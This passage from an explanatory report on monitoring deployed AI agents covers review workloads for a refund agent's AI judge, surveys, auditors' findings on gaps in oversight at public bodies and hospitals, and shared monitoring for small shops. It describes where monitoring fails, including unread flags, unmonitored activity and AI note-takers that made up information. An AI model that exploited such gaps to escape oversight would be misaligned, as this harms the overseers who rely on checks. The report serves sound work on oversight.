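If the volume doubles to 80,000 cases, the flags double to 1,952. The random sample can stay at 400, because the total number of cases hardly affects a sample's precision. The work then takes 235 hours, which requires about 1.6 reviewers.

If the retailer doesn't hire anyone, its one reviewer will have 110 hours left after reading the random sample, enough to check 1,100 of the 1,952 flags.

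| Month | Departures | Found among the flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 cases, all flags read | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| 80,000 cases, all flags read | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 80,000 cases, 1,100 flags read in order of arrival | 400 | 203 | 197 |
| 80,000 cases, 1,100 flags read from the highest score down | 400 | 312 | 88 |

The volume has only doubled, but a reviewer who reads the flags in order of arrival misses almost ten times as many departures as before. She misses far fewer if she starts with the flags the judge scores highest. The 518 highest-scoring flags contain about 280 departures, and the other 582 she has time to read contain about 32. The retailer loses little by sorting the flags this way, as long as it keeps the random sample.

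The workload also rises when the agent gets worse. If the departure rate goes up from 0.5% to 2% at the original volume, the judge flags 1,504 cases instead of 976, and the month's reading takes 190 hours. A team with no spare hours would therefore fall behind when its findings matter most.

One reviewer is too few even in an ordinary month. The 138 hours leave 12 for investigating alarms, confirming repairs, testing new models and measuring the judge again, with nothing set aside for holidays. Two people could cover for each other and label some cases independently.

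### What surveys show

Participants in NIST's workshops described similar shortages, according to Rao and colleagues. They said that thorough monitoring is expensive, especially when agents carry out long tasks, and that it is hard to hire experts and train existing staff. One complained that months can pass before a new hire starts work. Another warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Participants also said that customers see little reason to pay extra for monitoring, so a vendor that builds it may not recover the cost.

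Some of the best figures on what organisations do come from hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the users, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring models after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% said they did not know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

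The question combined evaluation and monitoring, so a hospital that had evaluated one model once could truthfully give the same answer as one that checked a few models every week. About half of the hospitals (51%) responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, location and ownership, but this cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had little monitoring to report.

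A more recent survey, UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), adds little. It summarises answers from "more than two dozen" leaders of health systems. Of these, 92% said that their organisation evaluates other companies' AI tools before deployment, and 44% had a dedicated testing platform. Even for a random sample of 25 people, the 95% interval around that 44% would run from about 27% to 63%. UPMC, a US hospital group, promotes its own testing platform on the same page, so this is in effect a vendor survey. The headline figures also concern tests before release and don't show how many systems anyone checks afterwards. The leaders named limited resources, too little time and scarce specialists as the main barriers to adopting AI, much as NIST's participants did for monitoring.

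Few makers of medical AI appear to have written plans for surveillance after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found such plans for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Reviews of this kind usually rely on public documents, so some manufacturers may have unpublished plans. Others may not follow the plans they published.

Companies that use software agents seem to want people to keep approving changes. Plumb reports that in the VentureBeat survey mentioned earlier, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July 2026 to 42% in August, while the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 75% to 56%. This may be because automated tests had let faults through. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported that at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests and then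 failed in front of customers in the past year. The earlier caution about self-selected respondents applies here too.

The survey figures are all self-reported, and nobody checked them against the respondents' records. Respondents may describe their organisation's policy instead of its practice, or not know about a system that another department installed. At the Australian tax office, more than 2,000 staff were using approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 the office had recorded six breaches of its policy on such tools. The employees who broke the policy had reported all six themselves. A count like this depends at least as much on employees' honesty as on how well they follow the policy.

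### Five gaps that auditors have found

Public auditors can ask for documents and compare them with what managers say, so their findings deserve more weight than survey answers. A control may have no owner or no measure, or the staff responsible for it may lack access to records, time or the power to act. Most of the systems in these audits advise officials or draft text and do not act alone, but the same gaps would be at least as serious for an agent that pays out money.

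In Ontario's government, a ministry assesses the risks of each AI project, a committee endorses the project, and the last step is to track it afterwards. The Auditor General of Ontario found that nobody was responsible for tracking, because the ministry in charge had not yet set roles, guidelines or timelines for it. One remedy is to require a named owner before approval. For example, the retailer's agent could get access to the payment service only when the inventory lists an owner and a deputy, and lose that access if both posts become vacant.

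An owner also has to know that a system exists. All ten agencies in the New South Wales audit kept AI registers, but the Audit Office of NSW found that four registers included only uses the agency had assessed under the state's formal framework. The unassessed uses, which most needed attention, were missing.

The Australian tax office had owners for its models but hardly any measures of how well they worked. The Australian National Audit Office found technical metrics for only one of the 14 models and no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of them. The tax office said metrics were difficult to develop for ten of the models, which look for patterns in unlabelled data. It also provided no evidence that it had tracked effects such as staff hours saved or extra revenue.

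People can still check the decisions that a model without labels leads to. If the model selects taxpayers for review, staff can record how often a review changes the tax due, and do the same for a random sample of taxpayers it did not select. The tax office already recorded how often reviews led to changes for two other models, which select claims for work-related expenses. Officers adjusted at least one claim in 97.86% of the closed cases for one model and 99.60% for the other. But the office's regular reports did not compare these figures with the rate before the models were introduced, so readers could not tell how much the models had helped.

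Companies with far more technical expertise can also leave some activity unmonitored. METR found this at OpenAI in 2026, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

Lack of access was the main problem in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where staff may use two general-purpose chat tools with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that nobody could identify which medical records staff had written with AI. The inspectors also searched the department's reports of errors and near misses, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. This could mean that the tools had caused no harm or that nobody had linked the harm to them.

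Staff were also using the tools for work that nobody had assessed them for. They had shared 135 prompts, or written instructions, through an internal application, and 79 of them were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The department required testing and ongoing monitoring for a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not for the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to a search engine. The remedy for the missing access is to mark AI-written text when staff create it and to store the tool, version and prompt with the record. Investigators could then compare the error rates of notes written with and without AI.

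To fix its monitoring, the Australian tax office planned to have a register of models and a common way of monitoring them by December 2026. In June 2024, however, it warned in a status report that a shortage of skilled staff and pressure on funding were affecting the project. Meanwhile, staff had to collect information about each model by hand. A retailer can avoid some of this strain by limiting an agent's growth to what the hours available for review can cover. A manager who wants to double the refund agent's volume would first have to pay for the extra 98 hours of review a month.

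Some staff can see a risk but lack the power to act on it. In 2025, the VA's patient-safety centre asked to add AI to the list of causes in the error-reporting system that the VA shares with the Department of Defense, but nobody made a formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors of only one meeting on AI with the digital health office. VA leaders had prioritised quick access to the tools, in line with a federal instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. One of them described a policy of pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

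After the inspectors published a warning in January 2026, the leaders gave the patient-safety centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre made plans to add the AI category. The department aims to carry out the inspectors' full recommendations by April 2027. A quality assurance team shouldn't need an outside inspector to get an answer. The retailer could require a written reply to any safety request within ten working days and let the team restrict the agent until the reply arrives.

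A hospital in Hebei, China, suspended one AI-supported service during an 18-month introduction of clinical AI until it had clarified who had authority over updates. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, the hospital's own account, recommends making clinical AI the responsibility of a permanent body that is independent of temporary project teams and has a formal mandate and the authority to make decisions.

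An organisation with several of these gaps should probably appoint an owner first, because the owner can then ask for the missing measures, access, staff and powers.

### Monitoring by small organisations

A shop with 400 refund claims a month can have one person read every case in 40 hours. If it cannot spare that time and uses an AI judge instead, it will struggle to measure the judge's sensitivity. At a departure rate of 0.5%, the shop has two departures a month, so collecting 100 for the measurement would take more than four years. Twenty such shops pooling their cases would have 100 in two and a half months.

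Pooling works only if the shops use the same configuration of the agent and similar limits, because a judge's error rates can change if either differs. The shops would also have to remove customers' personal details before sharing cases, and some may not want competitors to see the complaints they receive.

The vendor can pool the data more easily because it already serves all the shops. It might notice a fault at one shop and warn the others the same day. But it has a commercial interest in reporting few faults, and it doesn't know whether a customer's vase arrived broken. Hospitals depend on vendors similarly. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their patient-record system. Hospitals that belonged to a larger group were more likely than independent ones to report evaluating models locally for accuracy and bias.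 This may be partly because hospitals in a group share staff, but groups may also have more money.

Sharing checks between organisations saves work but can also spread mistakes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, vetted AI note-taking systems so that doctors and other health professionals could buy from an approved list. The Auditor General of Ontario found that, in the agency's own tests, 12 of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine made up information. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the score and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%, and there was no minimum score for accuracy. The agency also accepted 11 approved vendors' own declarations in place of outside audit reports or security certificates. A small practice that relied on the list would have been exposed to all these weaknesses. Supply Ontario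 has since agreed to set minimum scores and now requires yearly security audit reports in its contracts for these systems, but it disagreed with giving accuracy and security more weight.

A small organisation could pay an outside reviewer, who has no stake in the agent's savings but may want to keep the client happy. The organisation should let the reviewer draw the random sample, and should plant a few departures from the agent's intended purpose each month to see whether the reviewer finds them. It should decide for itself what counts as a departure, and keep the power to stop the agent because an outside firm may be unreachable at weekends.

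Most small organisations would probably do best to rely on the vendor or a shared service to test new models, use fixed rules to limit payments, and read some of their own cases. Reading fifty random cases a month takes five hours. Fifty clean cases rule out only departure rates above about 6%, but a year of clean samples lowers that bound to about 0.5%, provided the agent and its use have not changed much. A shop that cannot spare five hours a month should have an employee release each refund the agent prepares, or not use the agent for refunds.
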